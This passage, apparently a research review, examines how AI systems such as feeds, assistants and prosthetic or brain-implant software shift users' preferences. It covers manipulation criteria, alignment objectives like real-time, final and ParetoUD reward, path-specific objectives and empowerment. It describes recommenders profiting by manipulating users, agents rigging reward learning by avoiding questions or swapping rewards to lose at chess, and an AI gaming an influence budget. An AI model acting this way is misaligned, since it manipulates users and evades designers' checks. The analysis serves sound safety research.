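This is a theory of well-being. An AI that treated it as permission to influence people would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he scores +100 if influenced and only +10 if left alone. Bykvist assumes for the sake of argument that the attitudes he counts are rational, autonomous and authentic. That assumption might exclude Bob's new enthusiasm, but then the verdict would depend on how Bob acquired it.

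Often there is no earlier judgement to weigh. Pettigrew acknowledges that many people have never settled how much their future selves should count. The blog post *nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) argues that nudging such people can violate their "formative autonomy", which they exercise when they decide what they value or what kind of person to be. Someone nudged into a career in law, for example, may never settle these questions. Psychological evidence suggests this will be common with AI assistants, because choosing seems to change preferences mostly when they are weak or uncertain.

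### Preferences about preferences

When Alice asked her assistant to refuse any future request for fast food, she expressed a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed using such preferences to choose which self to become. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child would ask whether they would rather be a person who puts friends and volunteering first or one who puts the child first.

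Pettigrew objects that meta-preferences often change along with the preferences they are supposed to judge. A new parent, for example, usually wants to be someone who loves their child. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George replies that most changes affect only ordinary preferences, and that meta-preferences can still guide us as long as they do not change too. An evaluator can check this for a particular user by recording both kinds of preference before the user starts using the AI and again later. Meta-preferences also may not deserve priority, since a person who loves cooking but wishes they were more ambitious might do better to drop the wish.

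Temporary changes are easier to judge. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person at 1 p.m. wants to spend five minutes on social media, but once logged on wants thirty. By 1:31 they wish they had stopped after five. The first and last preferences agree, and the middle one lasted only while the app was open, so there is good reason to favor the other two. A user whose assistant is always present may never reach the equivalent of 1:31, which is another reason to ask people what they want after a washout.

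After a lasting change, the user has no neutral moment from which to judge it, and Paul's work suggests that asking them beforehand may not help much either. She calls an experience transformative if a person cannot know what it is like until they have had it and it changes the values by which they would judge it. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. A user who agrees in advance to a profound change cannot fully imagine it, so their consent is weaker evidence that the result is acceptable than it appears to be.

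### How the change came about

Ammann judges a change in preferences by the process instead of the result. For example, Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that reveres it and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Since both end up with the same taste, any objection to Elsa's case must concern how she acquired it. Ammann proposes assessing the process by how far the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

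A third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender repeatedly suggests videos about it. Finley did not set out to learn about jazz, and the company's commercial interests shaped the feed, but nobody coerced Finley. Ammann regards this case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Many real users of recommenders are probably in Finley's position.

Definitions of manipulation make the idea of a bad process more specific. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. It treats the loss of autonomy as a deeper harm than any loss of money. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four elements in existing definitions: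 incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Incentive, intent and harm are all hard to use as tests of whether an AI has manipulated someone. A system can have an incentive to manipulate and not act on it, or can manipulate someone by chance without one. Intent is hard to establish because nobody can inspect the system's reasoning directly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring it from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or the foreseeable effects, much as negligence law does. Foreseeable effects are the most useful of these to designers, who can check for them before release. Harm doesn't settle the question either, because people disagree about whether a beneficial nudge can still wrong someone. One example is making organ donation the default, which greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia.

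Covertness is central to most definitions of manipulation, but evaluators cannot reliably detect it by asking users. People may misunderstand how the system works, and the question may prompt them to say that it tried to change them. An experiment is more informative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, and measures changes in belief to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation reduces its effects. An evaluator could similarly tell a randomly chosen half of users what the AI is optimising. If the induced shift is smaller in that half, it probably depended on users not knowing this.

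Some manipulation would still work if it were disclosed. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of guilt trips, which can work without being hidden. A companion chatbot might openly beg a lonely user not to log off.

Process tests can also be too lenient. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes people who keep scrolling when they would rather stop, putting off laundry today and perhaps losing years over a lifetime. Their feed could still pass a process test, since every video may be honest and the exit always visible. An exit is also less useful after a change than during it, because a person who has come to love the feed no longer wants to leave. However, requiring every change to be reversible would be too strict, because it would rule out teaching someone to read. A better rule would require that the user can stop while the change is under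 way, and that the AI does not make stopping harder as the change continues.

### When people come to want less

Adaptive preferences are those people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster described them using the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach must be sour. Martha Nussbaum and others worry that people living in deprivation may report being content because they have stopped hoping for more. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this worry as a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of well-being. Serene Khader gives a narrower account, in which a preference is suspect when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better conditions and with a chance to reflect.

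Assistive devices can produce such preferences without any deception. A wearer whose decoder has slowly become worse at delicate grips may give up the guitar and eventually say they never cared much for it. Their satisfaction scores would recover, and the manufacturer might conclude that the problem had gone away.

An evaluator who looks for adaptive preferences can easily find them in anyone whose life the evaluator would not want. *Disability and adaptive preference* (Barnes, 2009) challenges the use of the idea to discount what disabled people say about their lives. Other critics make the same complaint about Western feminists who dismissed the preferences of women in poorer countries. Unjustified mistrust of people who already struggle to be heard is itself an injustice, and it can serve as an excuse for interfering in their lives. It is also circular to discount a deaf person's contentment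 on the grounds that nobody could really be content to be deaf. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* says that definitions of disability should not stipulate that it is harmful.

Evaluators can still investigate the guitarist's case despite these criticisms. The wish faded after the device got worse, and an engineer can repair the decoder and see whether the wish returns. The criticisms would carry more weight if the only evidence were that the wearer was happy with one hand. Evaluators who question the judgement of a person who refuses a prosthesis should just as readily question that of a person who loves one, particularly when the manufacturer is paying for the evaluation.

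### What people with brain implants report

Deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain, can change what people want without giving them a reason. Mantione, Figee and Denys reported in 2014 on a man who was treated with it for obsessive-compulsive disorder and developed a sudden passion for the music of Johnny Cash. When the stimulation stopped, he went back to his old favourites. The change bypassed his deliberation, so it would fail a strict process test. That seems too harsh, because he had agreed to the treatment for a serious illness and the side effect was harmless and reversible.

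Other effects of stimulation are harder to dismiss. In 2006, Schüpbach and colleagues published interviews with 29 people with Parkinson's disease, some of whom felt strange to themselves after surgery even though they could move much better. A standard based only on movement, which the patients had asked the surgeons to improve, would count these operations as straightforward successes.

The hardest case for the standards is a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease whom Leentjens and colleagues described in 2004. When his deep brain stimulator was on, he could move but was manic and ran up serious debts. He was clear-headed but bedridden when it was off. Medication did not control the mania. His doctors asked him to decide while the stimulator was off, when they judged him competent. He chose to have it turned on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

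His approval while manic would have counted for little, since the device had helped to produce it. The doctors therefore relied on his judgment when the stimulator was not altering it, although he was then under heavy pressure from the disease. The difficulty Paul describes was also smaller than usual, because the patient had already lived in both states and knew what he was choosing between. Few people facing a transformative change have this advantage, but users of an AI that can be switched off could often have it.

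An implant can change someone's sense of self without stimulating the brain. In 2019, Gilbert and colleagues published interviews with six people who had tried an implant that monitored their brain activity and warned them when an epileptic seizure was likely. It only gave advice and left decisions to the wearer. Some gained confidence and a stronger sense of control, while others became distressed and felt they had lost control. One woman came to experience the device as part of herself, and she grieved the loss of that part when the company ran out of money and she had to have it removed.

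By most of the standards, the change in her was acceptable. She had volunteered, the device worked openly, and she valued who she had become. But the change ended because of the company's finances, not because she chose to end it. The ability to reverse a change protects users only if they decide when to use it, and a manufacturer that expects people to build their lives around a device should arrange for its upkeep in advance.

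This evidence comes from single cases and small groups, and the interviews rely on what people remembered and chose to tell. It can show that a standard for acceptable change gives an implausible answer, but not how often implants change people in these ways.

### A decision procedure

No single standard works in all of these cases, but several are reliable when they agree. An evaluator who has found an induced shift could proceed as follows.

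1. **Identify what changed.** If the user has only gained a skill they asked for, the usual care over safety and consent is enough. If their preferences, values or sense of self have changed, continue.
2. **Examine the process.** Reject the change if the AI deceived the user, hid what it was steering them towards, exploited a weakness or made it harder to stop, even if the user is now glad of it. A method that bypasses deliberation, such as brain stimulation, can still be acceptable if the user agreed to it beforehand, knowing the risks.
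3. **Compare the user before and after.** Use a record made before the AI arrived and, where it is safe, an answer given after a period without it. Ask at both times which outcome they prefer and how satisfied they are with their life. Accept the change if they favour it both times and their satisfaction has not fallen. If they oppose it both times, reverse it as far as possible.
4. **Leave the remaining cases to the user's own advance choice.** These include cases where the earlier and later answers conflict, where satisfaction has fallen, or where the user had no settled view to begin with.

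An advance choice only works if the user makes it before the AI has had much influence on them, ideally after a short trial with and without the AI. The user should say which changes they welcome, who may speak for them if their judgement is in doubt, and when the choice expires. Without an expiry date or a way to revise it, an advance choice would bind them as tightly as resolute choice does. If the user has made no choice, the AI should take the course that is easiest to undo while someone asks them which changes they would accept.

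Under this procedure, Bob's trainer in conspiracy theories fails at the second step if it hid its aim. If it did not, it fails by the fourth step at the latest, because Bob would have refused in advance. Diana could choose a day when she is neither exhausted nor fresh from the gym to decide how many refusals her trainer should accept. Alice chose in advance when she told her assistant to refuse fast food, but she did not say what would end that instruction. If she had added "until my doctor says I have recovered", the assistant could have distinguished a recovery from a craving.

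## Choosing what the AI should optimise

A designer has to decide what to train the system to do before anyone can judge how the user has changed. The alignment target is the quantity or condition that designers build an AI to satisfy on the user's behalf. The user's reward function could serve as the target if preferences never changed, but they do, so the designer has to choose which of the user's successive reward functions to use to score each step.

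### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways of choosing what the AI should optimise. They find that each one either can reward unwanted influence or is so cautious that it often rules out any action.

| Objective | The formula in words | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's preferences at each step score that step | Satisfaction as it happens | Making the user easier to satisfy can pay |
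| Final reward | The preferences the user ends up with score every step | Approval in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The preferences the user started with score every step | Loyalty to the original wishes | It can trap the user in old preferences, or change them as a means to an old goal |
| Natural-shifts reward | The preferences the user would have had at each step without the AI score that step | What the user would have wanted anyway | It gives no credit for helping the user develop further, and can still reward influence |
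| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the user's preferences must follow the course they would take under inaction | Satisfaction without influence | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The user's current preferences score the current step, and later steps do not count | Immediate satisfaction | Clickbait still pays, and the AI cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | One reward function, which the designers consider the right one, scores every step | Whatever that function values | The designers may choose badly |
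| ParetoUD | Every reward function the user could come to have must score the policy at least as high as inaction. Among policies that pass, no other may do better by one function and at least as well by the rest | Improvements that nobody the user could become would regret | Often only inaction qualifies |

(UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", the requirement that every reward function rates the policy at least as highly as inaction.)

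Final reward gives the AI even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does. With a horizon of one step, an AI optimising real-time reward does nothing to Bob. Final reward uses Bob's judgement after the AI has acted, so showing him the conspiracy video scores 100 and doing nothing scores only 10. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the standard way of training chat assistants resembles final reward, since people compare replies after reading them, when the replies may already have flattered or persuaded them.

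Initial reward seems safer because the AI cannot alter preferences that designers have already recorded, but it can cause reward lock-in, in which the AI holds a user to those earlier preferences or steers them back to them. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when designers record his preferences, the best policy keeps showing him conspiracy videos and draws him back in if he later loses interest by himself. Asking Bob again may not fix this, because while he is still watching he will ask for more.

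Optimising initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences, as it would with Derek, the aspiring poet. Natural-shifts reward has the same problem, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI.

An assistant that keeps updating its record of a user can still hold them back, according to a model by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. At each step, the assistant's estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's values. The user's values move a fraction α of the way towards the estimate, because the user relies on the assistant, and a fraction *w* towards the values that would suit their circumstances. The full model also includes random exploration and the influence of other people. Without these, and if circumstances change at a steady rate *v*, the user ends up trailing behind them by

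(*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

With no assistant, the gap would be *v*/*w*. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 makes it five times as large, while one that updates ten times faster (λ = 0.5) makes it only 1.4 times as large. People in the model also use the assistant more when it agrees with them, even if neither has kept up with changes in the world. Tomašev and colleagues therefore argue for assistants that adapt. Their model assumes that circumstances determine a best set of values and that an assistant can only pull people towards their past values, so it cannot represent an assistant that leads people to new ones.

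Real-time reward adds up scores from different states of mind as if a point meant the same in each. ParetoUD avoids this problem by only comparing a reward function's total for one policy with the same function's total for another. The drawback is that any state the user could reach, including the worst, can rule out a policy. Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, so ParetoUD leaves her on the couch.

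### Ten steps with a prosthetic hand

An invented example shows how the objectives differ. At each of ten steps, the software in a prosthetic hand selects either manual grasping, in which the user controls the grip, or automatic grasping, in which the hand does. The user starts out liking manual grasping. An automatic step makes them reliant on automatic grasping from the next step, and a manual step reverses this.

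| The user's state | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Likes hands-on control | 2 | 1 |
| Reliant on the automatic mode | 0 | 3 |

Always-automatic earns 1 + 9 × 3 = 28 in real-time reward and always-manual earns 10 × 2 = 20, so training on real-time reward favours always-automatic, which makes the user reliant. Always-automatic is worth 10 and always-manual 20 by the user's initial preferences, but by the reliant user's preferences always-automatic is worth 30 and always-manual 0.

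When manual control and automatic grasping are the only modes, ParetoUD allows whichever one the designers define as inaction. If manual control counts as inaction, any automatic step would bring the total by the initial preferences below 20, so ParetoUD allows only manual control. If automatic grasping counts as inaction, a policy has to match the reliant user's total of 30, so ParetoUD allows only automatic grasping.

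Suppose the engineers add a coaching mode, which helps with the grip while the user stays in charge. It scores 2.5 per step with the hands-on user and 3 with the reliant user, and it does not change either user's preferences. Coaching at every step scores 25 in total under the first reward function and 30 under the second, and no policy scores higher under either.

| Objective | Choice without coaching | Choice with coaching |
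|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Always automatic (28) | Automatic at the first step, then automatic or coaching (28) |
| Final | Always automatic (30) | Any mix of automatic and coaching with at least one automatic step (30) |
| Initial, natural-shifts, constrained real-time, myopic | Always manual (20) | Always coaching (25) |
| Privileged, if the designers favour hands-on preferences | Always manual (20) | Always coaching (25) |
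| Privileged, if they favour reliant preferences | Always automatic (30) | Any mix of automatic and coaching (30) |
| ParetoUD, with manual as inaction | Always manual | Always coaching |

Real-time reward is still higher when the AI makes the user reliant, although coaching is best under both reward functions. One automatic step earns the AI 1.5 points less than coaching would, but the user, now reliant, scores the same coaching half a point higher in each of the nine remaining steps, which adds 4.5 points. Carroll and colleagues note that optimising real-time reward can rule out a policy that is best under every reward function, as it does here.

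Myopic reward leads to a good choice here only because the user starts out hands-on. If a fault triggers one automatic grasp, the user is reliant at the next step and gives automatic grasping a score of 3 and manual grasping a score of 0. Without coaching, a myopic hand would then stay automatic permanently.

Adding a better mode resolved a conflict that no choice of objective could resolve. If ParetoUD permits only inaction, designers can take that as a reason to look for options that people would welcome both before and after getting used to them.

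### Predicting shifts and penalising them

The scores above include the user's reactions, which a real designer would have to estimate. Carroll and colleagues estimated such reactions for a recommender in 2022. They predicted how it would change its users, compared the predicted changes with changes they considered safe, and trained a new recommender with a penalty for the difference.

The predictions came from their neural network, which infers preferences from past choices. It represents each item, and each user's preferences, as a list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to that user. The researchers assumed that a user's chance of choosing an item grows exponentially with its value. When they gave the network a somewhat wrong version of this rule, its preference estimates stayed close to the best achievable. Its predictions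 of choices got worse, which would give a designer some warning that the rule was wrong.

The researchers considered it safe for preferences to stay as they were at the start or to develop as they would under random recommendations. They called the second kind of development "natural shifts".

The penalty measures how much more the recommended items are worth to the user under their current preferences than under the preferences they would have had on a safe course. It does not measure how far preferences have moved. A recommender can therefore change someone's tastes without a penalty if it keeps suggesting items they would have valued just as highly anyway. With equal weights, the new objective amounts to an equal mixture of real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward, which value an item by the user's current, initial and natural preferences respectively.

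The researchers tested the method on simulated users who gradually adopted whatever preferences they expected to be easiest to satisfy. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain by shifting users toward those preferences. The table compares the scores of the long-horizon recommenders with those of myopic ones, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Preferences that set the score | Myopic | Myopic, with penalty | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, with penalty |
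|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 6.20 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | 3.61 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | 3.10 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 12.90 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender with the penalty was likely to get the highest sum because it was trained on that sum, so the drop in its score by current preferences is more informative. That score, which a company would see as engagement, fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The study describes the drop as slight, but few companies would agree. Planning ahead lowered the sum when the objective ignored the harm, but raised it when the penalty was included.

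These recommenders trained directly on the artificial users. A company would probably have to train on a learned model of its users, since training on real people is slow and risky. When the researchers used a learned model, the penalty still worked, with a sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 without it. But the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's score by natural preferences, putting it at 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. A designer who relied on the model would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but thought the worse one mildly beneficial. Real users would be harder to model, because their preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world.

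### Making influence worthless to the AI

Besides penalising an AI for influencing users, designers can calculate its reward so that influence doesn't increase it. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proposes rewarding a feed for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't earn the feed more reward, because the model's predictions stay the same.

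Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this idea. They call something a delicate state if it is hard to say which values of it are good and easy to do damage by changing it on purpose. Preferences and political beliefs are examples. A path-specific objective counts every effect of an action on the reward except those that pass through the delicate state. It works as follows:

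1. The designer chooses a default behaviour, such as random recommendations.
2. A simulation shows how the user's preferences would develop under that default.
3. The objective scores each possible action as if preferences had developed that way, while everything else responds to the action itself.

In the paper's simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way round. But if the person falls into the river by accident, it takes the short way.

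This flexibility would cause trouble in the prosthetic hand without a coaching mode. One accidental automatic grasp makes the user reliant, and the objective takes that reliance as given. Automatic now scores 3 and manual 0, so the hand chooses automatic at this step and every later one. The AI would never make the user reliant on purpose, but the objective also gives it no incentive to reverse reliance that arises by accident.

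Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a feed with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people become more interested in whatever they see. They tried three defaults: random recommendations, a slight strengthening of each user's favourite interest, and no change. All three slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. They reduced accuracy only a little and added less than 15% to the training time. Even a feed that recommended articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate feed caused more because it showed people the same topics more often.

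Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them seldom do harm. In their counterexample, the content that most interests someone, given their current views, also happens to radicalise them, so a feed will recommend it even without an incentive to radicalise anyone. Beyond a single step, designers also cannot measure how much of an action's effect on the reward passes through the user's preferences, even with a perfect experiment. They need a simulation or further assumptions, and the result is only as accurate as these.

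### Preferences as facts to discover

An assistant usually learns what its user wants while already acting for them, so it can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and accepts the answer. If the child knows that the mother would say banking, which brings a reward of 10, and the father medicine, which brings 1, the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls this learning process riggable because the learner's actions affect which reward function it should expect to end up with.

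If the parents would always give the same answer, asking either one only reveals a fact. The process is then uninfluenceable, meaning the right reward function depends on things the learner can find out but cannot change.

A riggable process can make an AI avoid asking questions. In one simulation, an agent could ask its parents which career to pursue, and both would have said medicine. It asked neither and went straight for the banker's money, because without an answer it could treat banking and medicine as equally likely. It credited itself with 4.9 points but earned −0.1 under the reward function its parents would have named. An assistant that learns this way might also avoid asking whether its user still wants to cut down on fast food.

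Checking averages can miss the problem. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its side loses. It does so because losing on purpose is easy. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the average is unchanged.

The proposed remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the AI. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise whatever reward people would have written down an hour from now if they had never switched it on. The agent can write down a reward itself, but it learns nothing from this about what people would have written. Applying the remedy to a user's preferences gives natural-shifts reward again, which depends on an inaction baseline.

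There are two objections to this remedy. First, as the paper itself points out, a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. That is a serious drawback for an assistant, whose users expect to correct it as they go. Second, the remedy assumes that users have a preference before the assistant asks about it. If people construct a preference while answering, as Slovic argues, there may be nothing to discover beforehand, and the way the assistant asks may affect the answer.

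### Helping without knowing what the user wants

Some researchers train the AI to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next, and leave preferences out of the objective. A person with four buttons has two bits of empowerment if each button reliably produces a different outcome, and none if all four do the same thing. The AI isn't rewarded for making its user easier to please, because the objective doesn't include user satisfaction.

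In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to assistance and tested it with people remotely controlling a simulated machine. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) made the calculation practical in more complex settings. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) adapted it to coding assistants. They reasoned that a programmer typing predictable code has little influence over the result, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

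A language model finds that point by estimating how likely each successive piece of a program is, given everything before it. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. The product of the first three is 0.81, but the product of all four is 0.32, which is below the threshold, so the assistant learns to stop after three pieces. The training needs only existing programs, not user ratings.

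In a study, 18 people preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. The results show that an assistant can be useful without learning from approval, although a short study of programmers cannot show how such an assistant would affect people's preferences over months.

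Empowerment has drawbacks as a general target. Alice asked for fewer options when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, but an assistant that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to keep fast food available to her. Empowering one person can also weaken another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) found that an assistant helping one user reduced a bystander's control in 27 to 96% of the simulated environments generated, depending largely on the assistant's objective and abilities. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) responds to such worries with a measure that combines many people's power over the long term and gives less credit for power that is risky or unequally shared.

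For devices, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, use a related measure, the mutual information between the user's commands and what the device does. If *x* is a command and *s* and *s*′ are the situations before and after it, the interface's score is

*I* = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | *s*, *s*′),

where *H* measures how unpredictable something is. The first term is high when the user gives varied commands. The second is low when an observer who saw only the movement could tell which command produced it. A keyboard with scrambled letters gives the typist as much influence as an ordinary one, but people press the wrong keys on it, so it scores lower.

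Twelve people tried the method with a computer mouse whose movements the software had rotated by a random angle. In less than half an hour, the method found rotations that let them reach targets faster than random ones did, without being given the targets. For some people, however, it settled on a rotation of 180 degrees, which moves the cursor in the opposite direction to the hand. This rotation scored highly because people can learn to reverse their movements reliably. The score does not distinguish an interface that suits the user from one the user has learned to put up with.

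The score can also penalise useful help. In data from a game about landing a spacecraft, an assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. Better play went with lower scores when control was measured one moment ahead, because the ignored commands looked like a loss of control. When control was measured at the end of each game, better play went with higher scores, because a player who has not crashed can still decide where to land. The designer therefore has to know how far ahead the user is trying to control things, which is already part of knowing what the user wants.

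### Limits on the whole course of change

Kanwal and Tran take the opposite approach and put the user's changing preferences at the centre of the objective. They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test, so it would often recommend doing nothing. In their proposal, the AI maximises its best estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, subject to five constraints:

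- **Inner coherence.** Conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values, added up over time, must stay below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end, the person must not strongly wish that things had gone some other way that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences must not move too far or too fast from the course they would have taken under a baseline.
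- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences must not grow on average.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should preserve their options.

The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an educational assistant, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor, which would allow the kind of change people want from teaching. Epistemic integrity is also a useful criterion because it could stop a feed from using false videos to turn a user into a conspiracy theorist, without requiring anyone to rank political opinions.

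Bounded influence has a precise formula. At each step, the shift is

Δ*t* = distance(average preferences under the AI, average preferences under the baseline).

The sum of these shifts must not exceed a budget *B*, and no single shift may exceed a limit δ. The prosthetic hand shows how an AI could exploit these rules. If hands-on preferences count as 0 and reliance as 1, with manual control as the baseline and no coaching mode, always-automatic uses 9 units of influence because the user is reliant at nine of the ten steps. With a budget of 3, the policy with the highest real-time reward is manual for six steps and automatic for the last four, which earns 12 + 1 + 9 = 22. The AI uses all its influence near the end and leaves the user reliant when the accounting stops. A limit of 0.5 per step would not necessarily prevent this, because the formula compares averages, and the AI could comply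 by making half of its users fully reliant.

Requiring reflective endorsement would not detect the problem either. The always-automatic policy makes the user reliant, and the reliant user then gives it 30, the highest possible score. Reflective endorsement depends on the user's preferences at the end, so it has the same weakness as final reward.

Kanwal and Tran do not specify how to separate the layers of preference, measure the distances, set the limits or choose the baseline. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) also argues that designers should judge whole interactions, because preferences emerge during them, and sets out a research agenda. Neither paper offers an objective that a company could use for training.

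### Targets for a prosthesis, a feed and an assistant

For a prosthesis, designers can separate carrying out the user's intentions from choosing how much help to give. They should optimise the decoder for success at the movements the user intends, because the AI cannot easily manipulate a result such as whether a jar is open. If the user cannot show or say what they intended, as with the fully paralysed people whom Reddy and colleagues mention, mutual information is a reasonable substitute. ParetoUD suits the choice between manual, automatic and other modes. A familiar fixed setting can serve as inaction, there are few modes to compare, and engineers can ask wearers about each one before and after they get used to it. If no new mode passes, the wearer keeps the familiar setting, which still works.

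A feed is better suited to natural-shifts reward, either through a path-specific objective or through the penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested. Few people open a video app to have their politics changed, so little is lost by giving the feed no credit for beneficial influence. A large platform also has the records from many different recommenders that the user model requires. The platform should update its model of preferences regularly, because a stale one would hold people to old tastes. But if it updates the model from clicks on the feed itself, the feed can again earn reward by influencing users. The platform could instead track changes in taste among a randomly chosen group of users who see a different feed. Someone who wants to broaden their taste, like Daniel with jazz, could ask the feed to treat that as a goal.

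None of the eight objectives works for an assistant without the user's help, because people often use assistants to change themselves. Approval of single replies is a particularly poor target. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) warns that companies usually collect preferences in single interactions, which is when an AI that seeks a relationship with its user is most appealing. Its experiments found that a system's personality can lead people to see it as a friend and want AI companionship in future.

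A better target is a privileged reward function that the user chooses, based on goals and limits they set in advance and can revise. Someone must still decide whose judgement counts, but the person affected makes that decision. Epistemic integrity should apply throughout, since few people would knowingly ask for false beliefs. Where the user has expressed no view, the assistant should prefer help that keeps their options open. If a student asks for help with an essay without saying whether they want to become a better writer, the assistant could offer an outline and comments first. The student can still ask for a finished draft, but if they get one immediately, they may never find out whether they wanted to write the essay themselves.

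## Limiting, testing and monitoring the AI's influence

An assistant that pursues goals its user has chosen can still change that user in unintended ways, because it understands the user imperfectly and the goals leave out a lot. Designers therefore also need to limit what the AI does during use, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. The drawbacks of these precautions are clearest in brain-computer interfaces. A limit that would only annoy someone watching videos could leave a person who speaks through an implant unable to finish a conversation.

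### An AI that helps to steer

Electrodes in a cap pick up the brain's electrical activity only faintly, so a cursor driven by it is hard to control. Engineers at UCLA added AI copilots that infer what the user is trying to do and help carry it out. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), four people tried the system, one of them paralysed from the waist down. They moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions.

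The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that, with the copilot, the participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate and the others at 2.1 times theirs. He could not complete the arm task alone, but with the copilot he finished it in about six and a half minutes, and the review gives his success rate as 93%. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the researchers think the system still needs work before it suits other users and settings.

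These figures measure what the person and the AI achieved together. A copilot that ignored the brain signals and steered to one of eight targets at random would still reach the correct one an eighth of the time. An evaluator can find out how much a copilot does alone by running it on scrambled signals. The result also affects what can be inferred about preferences from a log. If a copilot tends to pick the nearest block, the log will make it look as if the user likes to start with that block.

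### A language model that finishes the sentence

Speech interfaces rely on AI even more. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man paralysed by ALS, which had also made his speech very hard to understand. He used a brain implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated 183,060 sentences. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimated which speech sound he was trying to make. Language models turned these estimates into likely words, and when he finished a sentence, a large language model re-scored the candidate sentences.

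When the participant repeated sentences from a screen, the latest version got 99.2% of words right. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) reports that a 2023 system with the same 125,000-word vocabulary size got 23.8% of words wrong with a different participant. His own conversations were harder to decode. He rated 53.3% of those sentences as correct straight away, corrected 12.9%, and left 26.1% as mostly correct.

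Language models pull the output towards common phrases. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, warn that this is a particular problem with unusual names, passwords, jokes and poetry. This pull can also make a mistake look certain. Suppose a man tries to say "Walter", and his brain signals give "water" a score of 2.1 and "Walter" 2.0. The scores are so close that the system should ask which he meant. But the language model adds 1.0 to the score for "water" because the earlier words in the sentence make it more likely. The lead grows from 0.1 to 1.1, which in models of this kind means odds of about three to one. A system that asks only about close calls will now say "water" without checking.

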